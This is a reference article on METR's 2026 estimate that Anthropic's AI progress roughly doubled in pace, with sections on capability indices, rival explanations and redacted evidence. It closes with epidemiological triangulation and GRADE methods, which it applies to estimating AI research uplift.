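If AI speeds up AI research, models should improve faster than they used to. Measuring the pace of improvement avoids having to guess how much a line of code or a finished task is worth to research, but it doesn't show how much of any change AI has caused. In autumn 2026, METR tried to estimate both the pace of progress at Anthropic and AI's contribution to any change in it. METR concluded that progress was about twice as fast as before, and that AI was probably the main reason.

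### How a capability index works

No single benchmark can track progress for long, because the best models soon approach the top score. A capability index combines many benchmarks, from old and easy to new and hard, into one score for each model. Epoch AI's version, the Epoch Capabilities Index, does this with item response theory, a method that exam boards use to compare students who answered different questions. The basic formula is

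score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a × (C − D)))

Here C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and a is how sharply the benchmark separates weaker models from stronger ones. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%. If a is 0.1, a model 10 points above the difficulty should score about 73%, and one 20 points above it about 88%.

A computer then searches for the values of C, D and a that best fit all the known results at once. Two models can be compared even without results on the same tests, as long as a chain of overlapping results connects them. The scale has no natural zero, so Epoch AI fixes it by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

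Anthropic's version of the index, AECI, covers about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal, according to *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, a summary of the method. Few results link the internal benchmarks to Epoch AI's public ones, so scores from the two versions are not directly comparable.

### Estimating a change of slope

To test for acceleration, Anthropic fits two joined straight lines to its models' scores over time:

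capability = k + r × t + s × u

In this formula, t is the time since the start of the data, and u is the time since the break between the lines, or zero before it. Models gain r points a year before the break and r + s points a year after it, so the new pace is (r + s) / r times the old one. According to *dprkay's Shortform* (2026), a series of posts on LessWrong, METR's newer line for Anthropic rises by about 29 points a year. If that is 1.9 times the earlier rate, the older line rose by about 15 points a year.

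A one-off jump can look like a lasting change in the rate of progress. Suppose models gain 15 points a year, but one unusually large model adds an extra 7. The gain that year is 22 points, almost one and a half times the usual amount, but later gains return to 15. Only a lasting change would suggest that AI is feeding back into its own development, and it takes several later models to tell it apart from a one-off jump.

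Epoch AI faced the same problem when it studied an earlier acceleration, in 2024. It fitted eight kinds of curve to data up to a certain date, tested how well each predicted models from the next six months, then added one more model and repeated the test. It also checked whether leaving out any single observation changed which curve did best. On three of four measures, the best fit was two lines, one for older models and one for reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. The reasoning models started from a higher level and improved two to three times as fast. Several other curves did nearly as well, so Epoch AI could not determine a precise growth rate.

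### METR's estimate for Anthropic

METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff working at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They held about 15 interviews and studied internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic let it use Claude for free, mostly to analyse the data. Chan and Huamani (2026) reported in the Associated Press article *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that Anthropic had invited METR in while preparing to sell shares to the public.

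Bot Mutiny gives these figures for the pace since October 2025, compared with the pace from March 2024 to October 2025:

| Estimate | New pace divided by old pace |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's models, main analysis | 1.9 (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Anthropic's models, other ways of analysing the data | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 |
| METR's overall judgement | About 2, though 1.3 or 3 would not surprise it |

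A ratio of 1.9 means that Anthropic's models progressed as much in one year as they previously had in nearly two. The other analyses matter as much as the interval, because a ratio of 1.1 would mean hardly any acceleration. METR's overall judgement covers only well-specified tasks, the kind AI does best.

METR offered two explanations for the lower figure of 1.4. The first is that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make the later rise look too steep and mean that 1.9 is too high. The second is that other developers' models may be more closely tuned to benchmarks than Anthropic's. If so, their scores may have made earlier progress look faster and the change since then look smaller, which would mean that 1.4 is too low.

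Unreleased models were important to the main estimate. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that Anthropic had estimated a ratio of about 1.7 before METR added recent internal models, which raised it to 1.9. The internal models also make it much harder to argue that progress jumped once, with Claude Mythos Preview, and then continued at its old rate, as an observer could still argue from public models alone.

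The result also differed from what most of the forecasters expected. According to Mowshowitz, METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration, and Ryan Greenblatt had predicted a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. METR is therefore unlikely to have reached its figure by favouring analyses that confirmed its views.

### How much of the change AI caused

METR guesses that AI accounts for most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80%, and calls this judgement substantially uncertain. The percentage applies to the increase in pace, not to all progress. If the pace has risen from 1 to 2, AI alone would have raised it to 1.8. If it has risen only to 1.4, the same share means AI alone would have raised it to 1.32.

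The main alternative explanation for the steeper line is training compute. But Anthropic was already enlarging its training runs before October 2025, so the older line includes the effect of that growth. Training compute could have made the line steeper only if it had started growing faster. METR saw Anthropic's compute figures and was confident that this had not happened, as Lorica also reports.

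Hiring is harder to dismiss from the public evidence. By dprkay's count, METR quoted 11 Anthropic researchers. Two mentioned hiring, one as the biggest cause of the acceleration and the other as one of the two biggest. But steady growth in staff would not make the line steeper, for the same reason as with compute. By Greenblatt's rule, a doubling of staff beyond the usual growth would speed up overall progress by a factor of about 1.3 at most. Hiring could explain part of a doubling in the pace of progress, but not most of it.

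AI tools also take time to affect the pace of progress. Once a model is available, researchers need time to learn how to use it, and their discoveries then have to go into a new model. dprkay guesses that improvements to pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, take three to six months to show up in a finished model. If AI caused an acceleration that began in October 2025, it must therefore have done so through tools that researchers had by the middle of that year, when AI was much weaker.

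Anthropic's code output, which in the last quarter of 2025 was 2.5 times its old level, supports the same conclusion. Under Kwa's simple formula and Greenblatt's rule, that increase makes overall progress only about 1.2 times as fast. METR likewise thinks that causes other than AI probably contributed more in late 2025 than they do now. One of the researchers it quoted favored a specific explanation other than AI, but Anthropic redacted that explanation.

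So METR's position is that the pace first rose for several reasons, and that AI is now the main reason it remains high. This is plausible because a one-off improvement in method speeds up progress only temporarily, so something else has to sustain the pace. But the argument depends on which improvements stopped speeding up progress and when, and that information is not public.

### What readers cannot check

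Anthropic could redact any non-public information from the assessment. METR could disclose that material had been redacted and whether a finding depended on it. METR was free to share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it aimed to withhold information "that could accelerate other AI developers".

The redactions make the second step of the argument harder to check than the first. The estimate of the new pace has a published graph and an interval, and dprkay tested other lines against it. Cotra, who works at METR but did not see the full version, writes that Anthropic redacted METR's reasons for attributing most of the acceleration to AI, along with a wide range of supporting evidence that progress had sped up. Mowshowitz adds that the analysis of possible bottlenecks is also missing. Without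 this material, readers cannot verify the 80% figure.

Publishing the redacted evidence in full might not settle the question. METR said that much of it had several plausible interpretations, and METR's researchers were as uncertain about it as Anthropic's. METR also did not see everything, because it lacked unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems and unreleased models.

METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, which at least shows readers where the gaps are. It has also evaluated models for several AI companies over a number of years, and vouching for a weak case would damage its reputation. Outsiders can test public models themselves, as Kinniment and colleagues did two weeks later, but those tests cannot show how a company's staff use AI.

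### Did a new training method reach Anthropic late?

The best-developed rival explanation starts from the acceleration of 2024, which came with reasoning models trained using large amounts of reinforcement learning. *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), an ongoing LessWrong series, attributes that acceleration almost entirely to OpenAI. Anthropic's models kept to their old trend until late 2025, when their rate of improvement also roughly doubled. This later change is visible on Epoch AI's public index without including any internal models.

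Each company therefore sped up once, by about the same factor, and the best models overall did not speed up twice. Nobody attributed OpenAI's acceleration to AI agents, because agents were still too weak. nostalgebraist asks why Anthropic's acceleration needs a different explanation, when the company may have made the new method work a year later than OpenAI did.

If Anthropic was catching up, that would also explain why the ratio falls to 1.4 when other developers' models are included, since its own line would become much steeper while the line for the whole industry changed less. METR's view of late 2025 is compatible with this. The two accounts differ mainly over 2026, and METR bases its case for that year on evidence that Anthropic redacted.

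Later models could help show whether a better training method or a feedback loop explains the faster pace. A better training method can make the line steeper once, as it did for OpenAI, but a feedback loop should keep making it steeper. If AI assistance is the cause, OpenAI should also speed up a second time, since its researchers use agents heavily too. dprkay suspects that Anthropic's line is already getting steeper, from about 1.5 times the old pace for much of 2026 to about twice the old pace now. This is still a guess, because there are so few models and the error bars are so wide.

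### Larger models and tuning to benchmarks

When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April 2026, the model looked like about six months of progress in two months on the company's index. *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, an essay from that spring, described two explanations as more likely than faster research. The result could be a fluke, or Anthropic could have made an unusually large training run that it could not repeat. Mythos Preview cost about five times as much to use as earlier models, which suggested that it was about five times as large.

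Later models have weakened both explanations, since a fluke or a single large run would not keep them on a steeper line. A jump could still account for part of the change. dprkay found that a jump at Mythos Preview, followed by a pace 1.63 times the old one, fits METR's graph quite well. The figure is 1.69 if the new pace begins ten weeks after an early version of the model became available, to give researchers time to benefit from it. Both figures are fairly close to METR's 1.9 and lie within its interval.

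How a jump fits with METR's finding on compute is less clear. dprkay wonders whether METR ruled out only faster growth in training compute, not a single large step. Mythos Preview may instead have followed the long-run compute trend while the smaller Opus models released around the same time fell below it. Anthropic's compute figures would show which explanation is right.

Tuning to benchmarks could also make the line steeper. Most of the benchmarks in AECI are Anthropic's own. If Anthropic began to train harder for such tasks in late 2025, its scores would rise faster than its models' usefulness elsewhere. Epoch AI's study of the 2024 acceleration provides a precedent. WeirdML, which gives models only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, was the only measure that showed no acceleration. Companies had not focused their training on such restricted conditions, though Epoch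 AI also had only about a year of earlier data, which made a change harder to detect.

An apparent conflict between two indices in the spring seemed to support this worry. Mythos Preview was far ahead of trend on Anthropic's index but roughly on trend on Epoch AI's, and the essay suggested this might be because Anthropic's index contained more coding tasks. A reader then pointed out that the Epoch figure was converted from Anthropic's scores to compare Mythos Preview with models from OpenAI and Google. Both figures came from the same data but compared Mythos Preview with different earlier models, so they are better evidence that Anthropic was catching up than that it had tuned its models to its own tests.

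### A scale without a natural unit

Saying that AI progress is "twice as fast" makes sense only if a point on the index means the same amount of progress everywhere on the scale. This is easy to check for distance or time, but capability has no natural unit, and nobody can show independently that going from 150 to 160 is as large an improvement as going from 130 to 140.

Whether the index shows AI progress speeding up depends on how its scale is defined. If the best model scores 130 one year, 140 the next and 150 the year after, progress looks steady. If the scale is relabelled so that 150 becomes 160, the second gain becomes 20 points and the pace seems to double. Yet every model keeps its rank, and with a suitably altered formula the index fits the benchmark results as well as before. The index avoids this ambiguity only by making the convenient assumption that scores on every benchmark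 follow the same S-shaped curve.

Moving or stretching all the scores together does not change the ratio between the new pace and the old one. Anthropic may have given the score of 130 to the wrong version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, according to the spring essay, but an error like that affects all the scores in the same way. The scale distorts the ratio only if it stretches in some places and not in others.

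Such stretching could happen because people design new benchmarks to separate the best current models. If recent benchmarks concentrate on skills that companies have just learned to train, the index will give more weight to those skills and progress will seem to speed up. The index could also hide a real acceleration, because dprkay suggests that benchmark designers may respond to progress in ways that tend to produce straight lines.

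The two companies' models sped up at different times, which partly answers this objection. If the scale were stretched above some level, any company's models would seem to speed up on reaching that level. OpenAI's models sped up in 2024, and Anthropic's presumably passed the same level well before they sped up in late 2025. A stretched scale alone therefore doesn't explain both accelerations, though it could still have exaggerated their size.

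The choice of unit also affects what an acceleration means. As dprkay points out, a steady rise on the index corresponds to exponential growth in time horizons. If the pace doubles, the index rises 30 points a year instead of 15. The doubling time for time horizons halves, so the gain in hours after a year is far more than twice as large. Both units describe the same models, and neither measures how much more useful the models are.

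The spring essay used revenue, which has a natural unit, as a check. The combined revenue of leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of 8-fold in early 2026. But growth sped up largely because Anthropic's share of the total rose. Anthropic had been growing about tenfold a year, and OpenAI three- to fourfold. Revenue also depends on prices, competition and the supply of chips, so it is a poor replacement for the index.

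### What a doubling would imply

Cotra considers METR's assessment the most important update on AI risk in a couple of years. She estimates that a doubling requires researcher uplift of about 10, and Anthropic's staff now informally report about 12 from internal models. She thinks a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year if the acceleration compounds. According to Lorica, METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

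The match between 10 and 12 is weaker support than it seems. The staff's figure is a kind of self-report that has overestimated AI's help before, and Cotra's depends heavily on her assumptions and on the size of the acceleration. Under Greenblatt's rule, researcher uplift must be about 4.2 if AI has multiplied the pace by 1.8. If AI has multiplied it by only 1.32, an uplift of about 2 is enough, which is well within the range of estimates for the spring.

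In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) has become much more confident that AI will soon fully automate AI research, because it is better at research than he had realised and is improving faster. He is only moderately more confident that progress would then keep accelerating without more compute. That requires better models to add a lot of research labour, extra labour to speed up research despite limited compute, and faster research to produce sufficiently better models.

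Davidson thinks the assessment is strong evidence that better models add research labour, but weaker evidence on whether compute will limit what that labour can achieve. If labour and compute had to grow in nearly fixed proportions, extra labour from AI could hardly have doubled the pace of progress while compute grew at its old rate. A weaker bottleneck could still appear later, once AI has added more labour.

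With a strong bottleneck (an elasticity of 0.5), the formula caps algorithmic progress at twice its starting pace. For AI to have made overall progress 1.8 times as fast, algorithms would have to be improving about 2.2 times as fast, which exceeds the cap. For overall progress to be 1.32 times as fast, they would have to be improving only about 1.5 times as fast. METR's higher figure, if AI caused it, would therefore rule out a bottleneck this strong, while the lower figure would not.

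If the acceleration came mainly from reinforcement learning rather than AI assistance, Davidson would conclude that a given amount of research produces more progress than he had thought. This would also strengthen the feedback loop once AI could do the research. He still thinks the loop might not sustain itself, but even then he expects full automation to make progress two to three times as fast.

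### Why the evidence comes late

A change in the pace of progress takes time to show. If the pace rises from 15 to 29 points a year, the new trend is only 3.5 points above the old one after three months. Two versions of what was probably the same Anthropic model differed by about 1.7 points, so a few months of results could easily mislead. After a year the gap is 14 points, which is much harder to attribute to chance. In the spring of 2026, a careful observer could reasonably have called Mythos Preview only a single data point.

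Outsiders wait even longer for this evidence, because the models whose scores did most to rule out a one-off jump were internal, and the public learned those scores only through METR.

AI's help also takes time to affect the index. The models that METR measured in October came from research done months earlier, with the AI tools of that time. If those tools have improved since, AI may already be speeding up research by more than the index shows. A capability index is the most direct evidence available, since it measures the progress that AI is supposed to accelerate, but it describes the recent past. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November along with the assessment, judged it plausible that Anthropic had already crossed its early-warning threshold with its models of 15 July.

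## Triangulation: comparing sources with different biases

Benchmarks, trials, surveys, company records and capability indices are all biased, but for different reasons and often in different directions. Triangulation makes use of these differences. *Triangulation in aetiological epidemiology* (Lawlor, Tilling and Davey Smith, 2017) defines it as strengthening a causal conclusion by comparing several approaches whose main biases are different and largely unrelated.

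Medical researchers more often combine studies by meta-analysis, which averages similar studies on the assumption that none of them is biased. If the studies all share a bias, the average has it too, with a narrower confidence interval than any single study. In triangulation, researchers keep the results separate and consider which errors could have produced each one. They usually end with a judgement about whether an effect exists and roughly how large it is.

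### Vitamin E and heart disease

In the 1990s, good evidence seemed to show that vitamin E protected the heart. *Vitamin E consumption and the risk of coronary heart disease in men* (Rimm, Stampfer and colleagues, 1993) followed 39,910 male health professionals for four years. After adjustment for age and several other risk factors, men who had taken at least 100 units of vitamin E a day for two years or more had a 37% lower risk of coronary disease (confidence interval 16% to 53%) than men who took no supplements. A large cohort study of women found a very similar result. Soon about one in four US adults was taking vitamin E.

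*Randomized trials of vitamin E* (2004) combined seven large trials and found almost no effect on cardiovascular events. The odds of an event were 2% lower with vitamin E, with an interval from 6% lower to 3% higher, which is incompatible with a benefit as large as the cohorts had suggested.

The disagreement pointed to confounding, where something else affects both the supposed cause and the outcome. Debbie Lawlor and colleagues studied 4,000 British women in their sixties. The women's fathers' jobs, and whether their childhood homes had a bathroom or running hot water, strongly predicted the vitamin levels in their blood decades later, according to the University of Bristol's *Vitamins not associated with reduced heart disease* (2004). *The possible importance of income and education as covariates in cohort studies* notes that adjusting for social conditions in childhood and adulthood weakened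 the link between vitamins and heart disease. The earlier cohort studies had adjusted for some differences between people, but not for differences over their whole lives.

Genetic evidence, which has different weaknesses, later provided another comparison. In Mendelian randomisation, researchers compare people who inherited variants that raise vitamin E levels with people who didn't. Because inheritance is largely a matter of chance, this resembles random assignment from birth. Wang and Xu (2019), in *Circulating Vitamin E Levels and Risk of Coronary Artery Disease*, used three variants and found slightly more heart disease with higher vitamin E. One variant also affects blood fats, which might have distorted the result, but leaving it out changed little. The genetic result makes it hard to argue that the trials, which lasted between 1.5 and 7 years, were too short to show a benefit.

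The two cohorts agreed closely and were both misleading, because they shared a bias. Failures like this were a major reason epidemiologists developed Mendelian randomisation, according to *Mendel's laws, Mendelian randomization and causal inference in observational data* (Davey Smith, Holmes and colleagues, 2020).

### What counts as triangulation

Lawlor and colleagues set five minimum criteria:

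- The comparison includes at least two approaches, and ideally more, whose main biases have different and unrelated sources.
- All the approaches address the same causal question.
- The comparison takes account of when each approach measures the exposure (the suspected cause) and for how long.
- The researchers state the main biases of each approach.
- They also state the expected direction of each bias where they can. Ideally, some of the biases run in opposite directions.

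Researchers should work out the direction of each source's bias before they compare the results. Otherwise they can explain away almost any disagreement by choosing a convenient bias afterwards.

Triangulation compares datasets with different biases, whereas a sensitivity analysis varies the assumptions applied to one dataset. The epidemiologist Neil Pearce made this distinction at a workshop recorded in the National Academies' *Triangulation in Environmental Epidemiology for EPA Human Health Assessments* (2022). Running several statistical methods on one dataset is not triangulation, because the same measurement errors affect them all. For example, the similar uplift figures that Kwa (2026) obtained with different elasticities are not triangulation, because they all start from the same eightfold code count. METR (2026) describes its survey as an attempt to "triangulate the truth" by asking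 about value in several ways, but a respondent's optimism can affect all of their answers.

### A worked example: blood pressure

Lawlor and colleagues show how the criteria work together by using three estimates that Ference and colleagues collected. Each is an estimate of how much coronary heart disease falls when systolic blood pressure, the upper number in a reading, is reduced by 10 points.

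| Approach | Data | Average time at lower pressure | Expected bias | Effect found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drug trials | 25 trials, 109,797 people | 4.6 years | Exaggerates | Smallest |
| Cohort studies | 61 studies, 958,074 people | 13.2 years | Exaggerates | Middle |
| Genetic study | 22,223 people with heart disease, 64,762 without | 54.9 years | Little | Largest |

The cohorts probably overestimate the effect because body fat and height are related to both blood pressure and heart disease. The trials overestimate it because the drugs reduce both systolic and diastolic pressure, but Ference and colleagues attributed the whole benefit to systolic pressure. Lawlor and colleagues reran the genetic analysis with newer methods and found little sign of bias.

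The trials and cohorts found smaller effects than the genetic study, the opposite of what we would expect if bias explained the differences. The effects increase with the number of years people spent at lower pressure, and the three results are broadly consistent once we account for duration. Lower pressure therefore seems to reduce the risk, and to reduce it more the longer it lasts.

Agreement is most convincing when the biases should have pushed the results apart. In a trial of 17,046 mothers in Belarus, half received encouragement to breastfeed. If the encouragement also led them to adopt other healthy habits, breastfeeding would look better at preventing obesity than it is. The trial still found no effect on the children's body mass index, so it supports other null results that could have come from different errors.

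### The 2025 restatement

*Evidence triangulation in health research* (Gutierrez, Glymour and Davey Smith, 2025, European Journal of Epidemiology) restates the method with more emphasis on checking, before comparing studies, whether they estimate the same quantity in similar people. Estimates of different quantities can sometimes be converted. Cholesterol trials lasting about five years find roughly 40% of the effect that genetic studies attribute to a lifetime of lower cholesterol, a ratio stable enough that researchers could in principle combine the two kinds of result. Without such a conversion, the comparison may have to remain qualitative.

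Their own example, on alcohol and dementia, is less clear-cut than the one on blood pressure. Cohort studies found the lowest risk among people who drank little or nothing, with a curved relationship at higher amounts. A Swedish twin study found no significant association with light or moderate drinking, while a Finnish one found the lowest risk among light drinkers. In one genetic study, the risk of Alzheimer's disease rose steadily with consumption. In another, alcohol didn't affect the risk but brought the disease on earlier. The genetic evidence casts doubt on a benefit from light drinking, but it has limited power to detect a curve. The twin studies are imprecise because few twins differ enough in their drinking.

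### Applying the method to AI research

The following application to AI research is this reference's own, not a published use of the method. The question is how large researcher uplift was at Anthropic in mid-2026. Of the leading developers, Anthropic has the most public evidence on this.

The directions of bias in the table are relative to that question, so a trial of older tools counts as biased downward even if its results were accurate for its participants.

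| Source | Quantity measured | Date | Main biases | Expected direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmarks | Capability | Up to autumn 2026 | Well-specified tasks, training for tests; weak elicitation | Probably up |
| METR's first trial | Task speedup | Early 2025 | Much older tools, familiar projects, withheld tasks | Down |
| METR's second trial | Task speedup | From August 2025 | Older tools, missing enthusiasts and withheld tasks | Down |
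| METR's transcript analysis | Time saved on tasks given to Claude Code | January 2026 | Optional tasks, generous time estimates | Up |
| METR's survey | Value uplift | February to April 2026 | Overrating and keen respondents; different jobs and older tools | Up for respondents, unclear for Anthropic |
| Anthropic's staff poll | Output, with speed or value unclear | March 2026 | Overrating, optional tasks | Up |
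| Anthropic's code count | Code merged per person | Second quarter of 2026 | Wordy and low-value code | Up |
| Epoch AI's Codex analysis | Manual work needed to reproduce code | Up to June 2026 | Optional features, uncertain time estimates | Up |
| Anthropic's capability index | Pace multiplier | October 2025 to October 2026 | Other causes of progress, tuning to tests; delayed effects | Probably up |

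All the sources from inside Anthropic probably err upward. The only sources that clearly err downward are METR's two trials, and neither took place at an AI company.

The trials do provide good evidence of change, for the same reason as the blood pressure results. Developers had become more reluctant to work without AI, which should have made AI look less helpful in the second trial than in the first. Yet the developers who returned for the second trial went from a slowdown to a speedup. AI probably became more useful to them, though chance could explain part of the shift.

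### A floor and a ceiling

Gutierrez and colleagues point out that biases in opposite directions can bound the true effect. An estimate that errs downward is a floor, and one that errs upward is a ceiling. Setting these bounds requires knowing only the direction of each bias, not its size. If there are several floors and ceilings, the highest floor and the lowest ceiling are the most informative.

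METR's second trial and its survey come closest to a matching pair. The trial's estimates correspond to a speedup of 1.22 for returning developers and 1.04 for new ones, while the survey's medians for value uplift range from 1.4 to 2. If the trial's estimates are all too low and the survey's medians are all too high, the uplift for skilled technical workers around the start of 2026 was between 1.22 and 1.4.

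That range is much too narrow to believe. Both of the trial's intervals extend to tasks taking 9% longer with AI, which would make people 0.92 times as fast. The upper limit of 1.4 depends on one wording of the survey question. A more cautious range is 0.9 to 2, which makes the largest claims doubtful for this group but doesn't establish that AI helped at all.

The trial and the survey also measure different quantities. If developers had submitted exactly the tasks they would have done without AI, their time savings would also be a lower bound on value uplift. METR thinks they probably submitted a mix of those tasks and ones they would do with AI.

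If AI keeps becoming more helpful, an old floor on uplift still holds, but uplift may rise above an old ceiling. METR's respondents expected their uplift to grow from 2 to 2.5 in the year to March 2027, which at a steady rate would raise the ceiling from 2 to only about 2.1 by June 2026. But in METR's fixed-task pilot, people with Claude Fable 5 were 1.8 times as fast as people with Opus 4.6, a model from February. If the same gain applied to all of a researcher's work, the ceiling would be 3.6.

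Both the floor and the ceiling depend on the population studied. Open-source developers spent the trial on software tasks, while researchers also read, plan and interpret results. If coding takes half of a researcher's time and AI helps with nothing else, a coding speedup of 1.22 makes the researcher about 1.10 times as productive under Kwa's simple formula. A ceiling for academics and founders may not apply to Anthropic's staff, who may get more out of AI and had earlier access to stronger models.

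For Anthropic, the safer ceiling comes from its own sources. The staff poll gives 4, and the code count gives 2.83 to 4, depending on how much research time went to coding before AI. Together with the floor from the trial, these put researcher uplift between about 1.1 and 4. Under Greenblatt's rule, AI was then making overall progress between 1.04 and 1.76 times as fast. If labour matters more than he assumes, with an exponent of 0.7, the upper figure becomes 2.09, just past Anthropic's alarm level.

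Benzinga (2026) reported in August that Anthropic thought AI had made its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast, and that it had become less confident of this. This judgement fits the bracket, but many other judgements would too.

### When the direction is a guess

A bracket fails if one of the directions of bias is wrong, and researchers have measured few of those in the table. METR measured how much people overrate AI, but only among the 16 developers in its first trial. The downward bias in the second trial is inferred, largely from what developers said about tasks they had withheld.

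That trial could also be biased upward if developers were out of practice at working without AI. If this had made manual work take 20% longer, tasks that take 18% less time with AI would take 0.82 × 1.2 = 0.98 of the time they used to take by hand. Measured against the developers' old speed, the floor would fall from 1.22 to 1.02.

Epidemiologists also have to guess the direction of bias. In an example about blood sugar in pregnancy, Lawlor and colleagues suspected that the dietary advice in a trial had affected birthweight in ways other than through blood sugar, but they couldn't tell in which direction. They still decided that the trial's biases would, on balance, exaggerate the effect of blood sugar. They also warn that some biases come to light only after the analysis has begun.

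It is easy to choose directions of bias that support an expected answer. This exercise assigned the directions after all the results in the AI table were public, so it doesn't meet the requirement to state them beforehand. Gutierrez and colleagues suggest registering a protocol in advance, although nobody has properly evaluated how well this works for triangulation. The repeat survey METR hopes to run would be a good opportunity to try it, because METR could publish the biases it expects before collecting answers.

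### Shared bias

Two sources share a bias if the same error could have affected both, even if their methods look completely different. For example, researchers can estimate the effect of cholesterol on heart disease from a trial of statins, which are drugs that block a particular enzyme, or by studying people with genetic variants that have a similar effect on the enzyme. If blocking the enzyme affects the heart in some way other than through cholesterol, both estimates will be wrong for the same reason. Lawlor and colleagues would therefore not triangulate these two estimates, and would look for variants that lower cholesterol by another route.

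Anthropic supplied most of the evidence about itself. It ran the staff poll, counted the code and produced most of the scores behind its index. Its February 2026 risk report also relied heavily on internal tests, monitoring and a survey that were not public, according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic says Claude now writes more than 80% of its merged code* notes that the company's later figures on code were unaudited and appeared days after it filed to go public. A company about to sell shares has a reason to publish impressive numbers, but it may also want to avoid a figure that would trigger its own safety commitments, so the direction of the bias these sources share is uncertain.

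Measures from the same supplier can have different errors. For example, wordy code inflates a line count but doesn't change anyone's memory of how long a task took. The line count could still influence the poll, because staff who see eight times as much code being merged may conclude that they have become several times as productive. Their answers would then partly reflect the code count.

Benchmarks and the index are linked more directly, because the index consists of benchmark scores. Anthropic may tune its models to its internal benchmarks, a possibility that Forecasting AI Futures' *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* also raises. If it does, both sources could rise together without an equal gain in research.

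Epoch AI's Codex analysis covers 7,524 merged pull requests in a public repository rather than a company's private records, so outsiders can check the data. However, it may share an error with METR's transcript analysis, because both rely on language models' estimates of manual work.

Shared bias is less of a problem when sources are used to set bounds on the true figure than when they are used to confirm each other. If two upper bounds are too high for the same reason, the true figure is still below both. But if the poll and the code count both give 4, and the same error could have raised both, their agreement is weak evidence that the true figure is near 4.

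### Choosing what to measure next

When sources disagree, listing their biases helps show which new evidence would be worth collecting. Another poll of Anthropic staff would probably add another upper bound, so a source inside the company that tends to underestimate would be more useful.

An outage of Claude could provide what epidemiologists call a natural experiment, in which an outside event, rather than a researcher, changes people's exposure. Anthropic could compare how much research its teams complete during outages with how much they complete at similar times when Claude is available. During a short outage, staff can hold meetings or read papers and leave the coding until later, so the loss of output would probably understate how much AI helps.

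Researchers can also test for bias with a negative control, a comparison in which the supposed cause can't have had an effect. Lawlor and colleagues used one to study breastfeeding and obesity. Breastfed children were less likely to be obese at age seven, but their parents were also less likely, to the same degree, to report pigeons in the home. Breastfeeding can't affect whether pigeons get in, so the families must have differed in other ways, which could also explain the difference in obesity.

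OpenAI's acceleration in 2024 can serve as a rough negative control for the capability index, because AI agents were then too weak to have caused it. The causes may have been different at Anthropic, but the steeper line alone is weak evidence that AI was responsible.

### Why counting sources misleads

The number of rows in the table that point to a large uplift is a poor guide to its true size. The poll, the code count, the transcripts and the survey all suggest gains of at least 1.4, while the trials suggest less. But the four higher results probably all err upward, and they might look much the same if the true figure were 1.2. Counting studies would have misled people about vitamin E in the same way when most of the evidence came from cohorts.

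Ranking the sources and keeping only the best would lose useful information too. Counting only randomised trials of work with and without AI would leave METR's two trials and exclude all the evidence about Anthropic's own staff. At the National Academies workshop, Pearce objected to scoring studies and discarding those with low scores, because a study with a known bias can be valuable when compared with one that has the opposite bias. He thought rating systems such as GRADE seemed convenient but were "taking it in the wrong direction".

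Regulators have reason to want such systems because they have to show how they reached a decision. Kristina Thayer of the US Environmental Protection Agency found triangulation appealing but difficult to turn into a standard procedure. Two careful groups could agree on every row of the AI table and still disagree about how certain the conclusion is.

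## GRADE: rating how certain the evidence is

GRADE (Grading of Recommendations Assessment, Development and Evaluation) is a standard procedure in medicine for deciding how certain a conclusion is. Panels that write clinical guidelines use it to rate the certainty of evidence as high, moderate, low or very low, and give a reason for every step. Guyatt, Oxman and colleagues (2008) warned in *GRADE* that recommendations can go wrong when panels ignore the quality of the evidence. Their example was hormone replacement therapy, which organisations had promoted to postmenopausal women for a decade. In 2025 Gordon Guyatt and many co-authors published a simpler version, Core GRADE, in seven BMJ papers.

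### How a rating works

*Core GRADE 1* (Guyatt, 2025) divides a clinical question into four parts: the population, the intervention, the comparison and the outcome. Raters assess each outcome separately, because a trial can be reliable about deaths but unreliable about quality of life if many patients stop answering questionnaires.

Raters also choose a threshold, which can be no effect or the smallest effect patients would consider important. *Core GRADE 2* (Guyatt, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) defines certainty as confidence that the true effect lies on one side of the threshold or within a particular range. If the best estimate is below the smallest important effect, raters judge how certain they are that the true effect is below it too.

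Evidence from randomised trials starts at high certainty, while evidence from other studies starts at low because people who receive a treatment may differ from people who don't in ways that statistical adjustment misses. Raters can then lower the certainty for five reasons, usually by one level each but sometimes by two.

| Reason | When raters lower the certainty |
|---|---|
| Risk of bias | Flaws in how researchers designed or ran the studies could explain the result |
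| Inconsistency | The studies disagree and nobody can credibly explain why |
| Indirectness | The people, treatment, comparison or outcome differ from those in the question |
| Imprecision | The confidence interval crosses the threshold |
| Publication bias | Researchers or sponsors have probably left unfavourable results unpublished |

The threshold chosen for the smallest important benefit can change the rating. In trials of corticosteroids for pneumonia, the drugs prevented 29 deaths per 1,000 patients, with an interval from 6 to 52. If the threshold is 5 deaths per 1,000, the whole interval lies above it and the rating stays the same. If the threshold is 10, the interval crosses it and the rating drops one level for imprecision.

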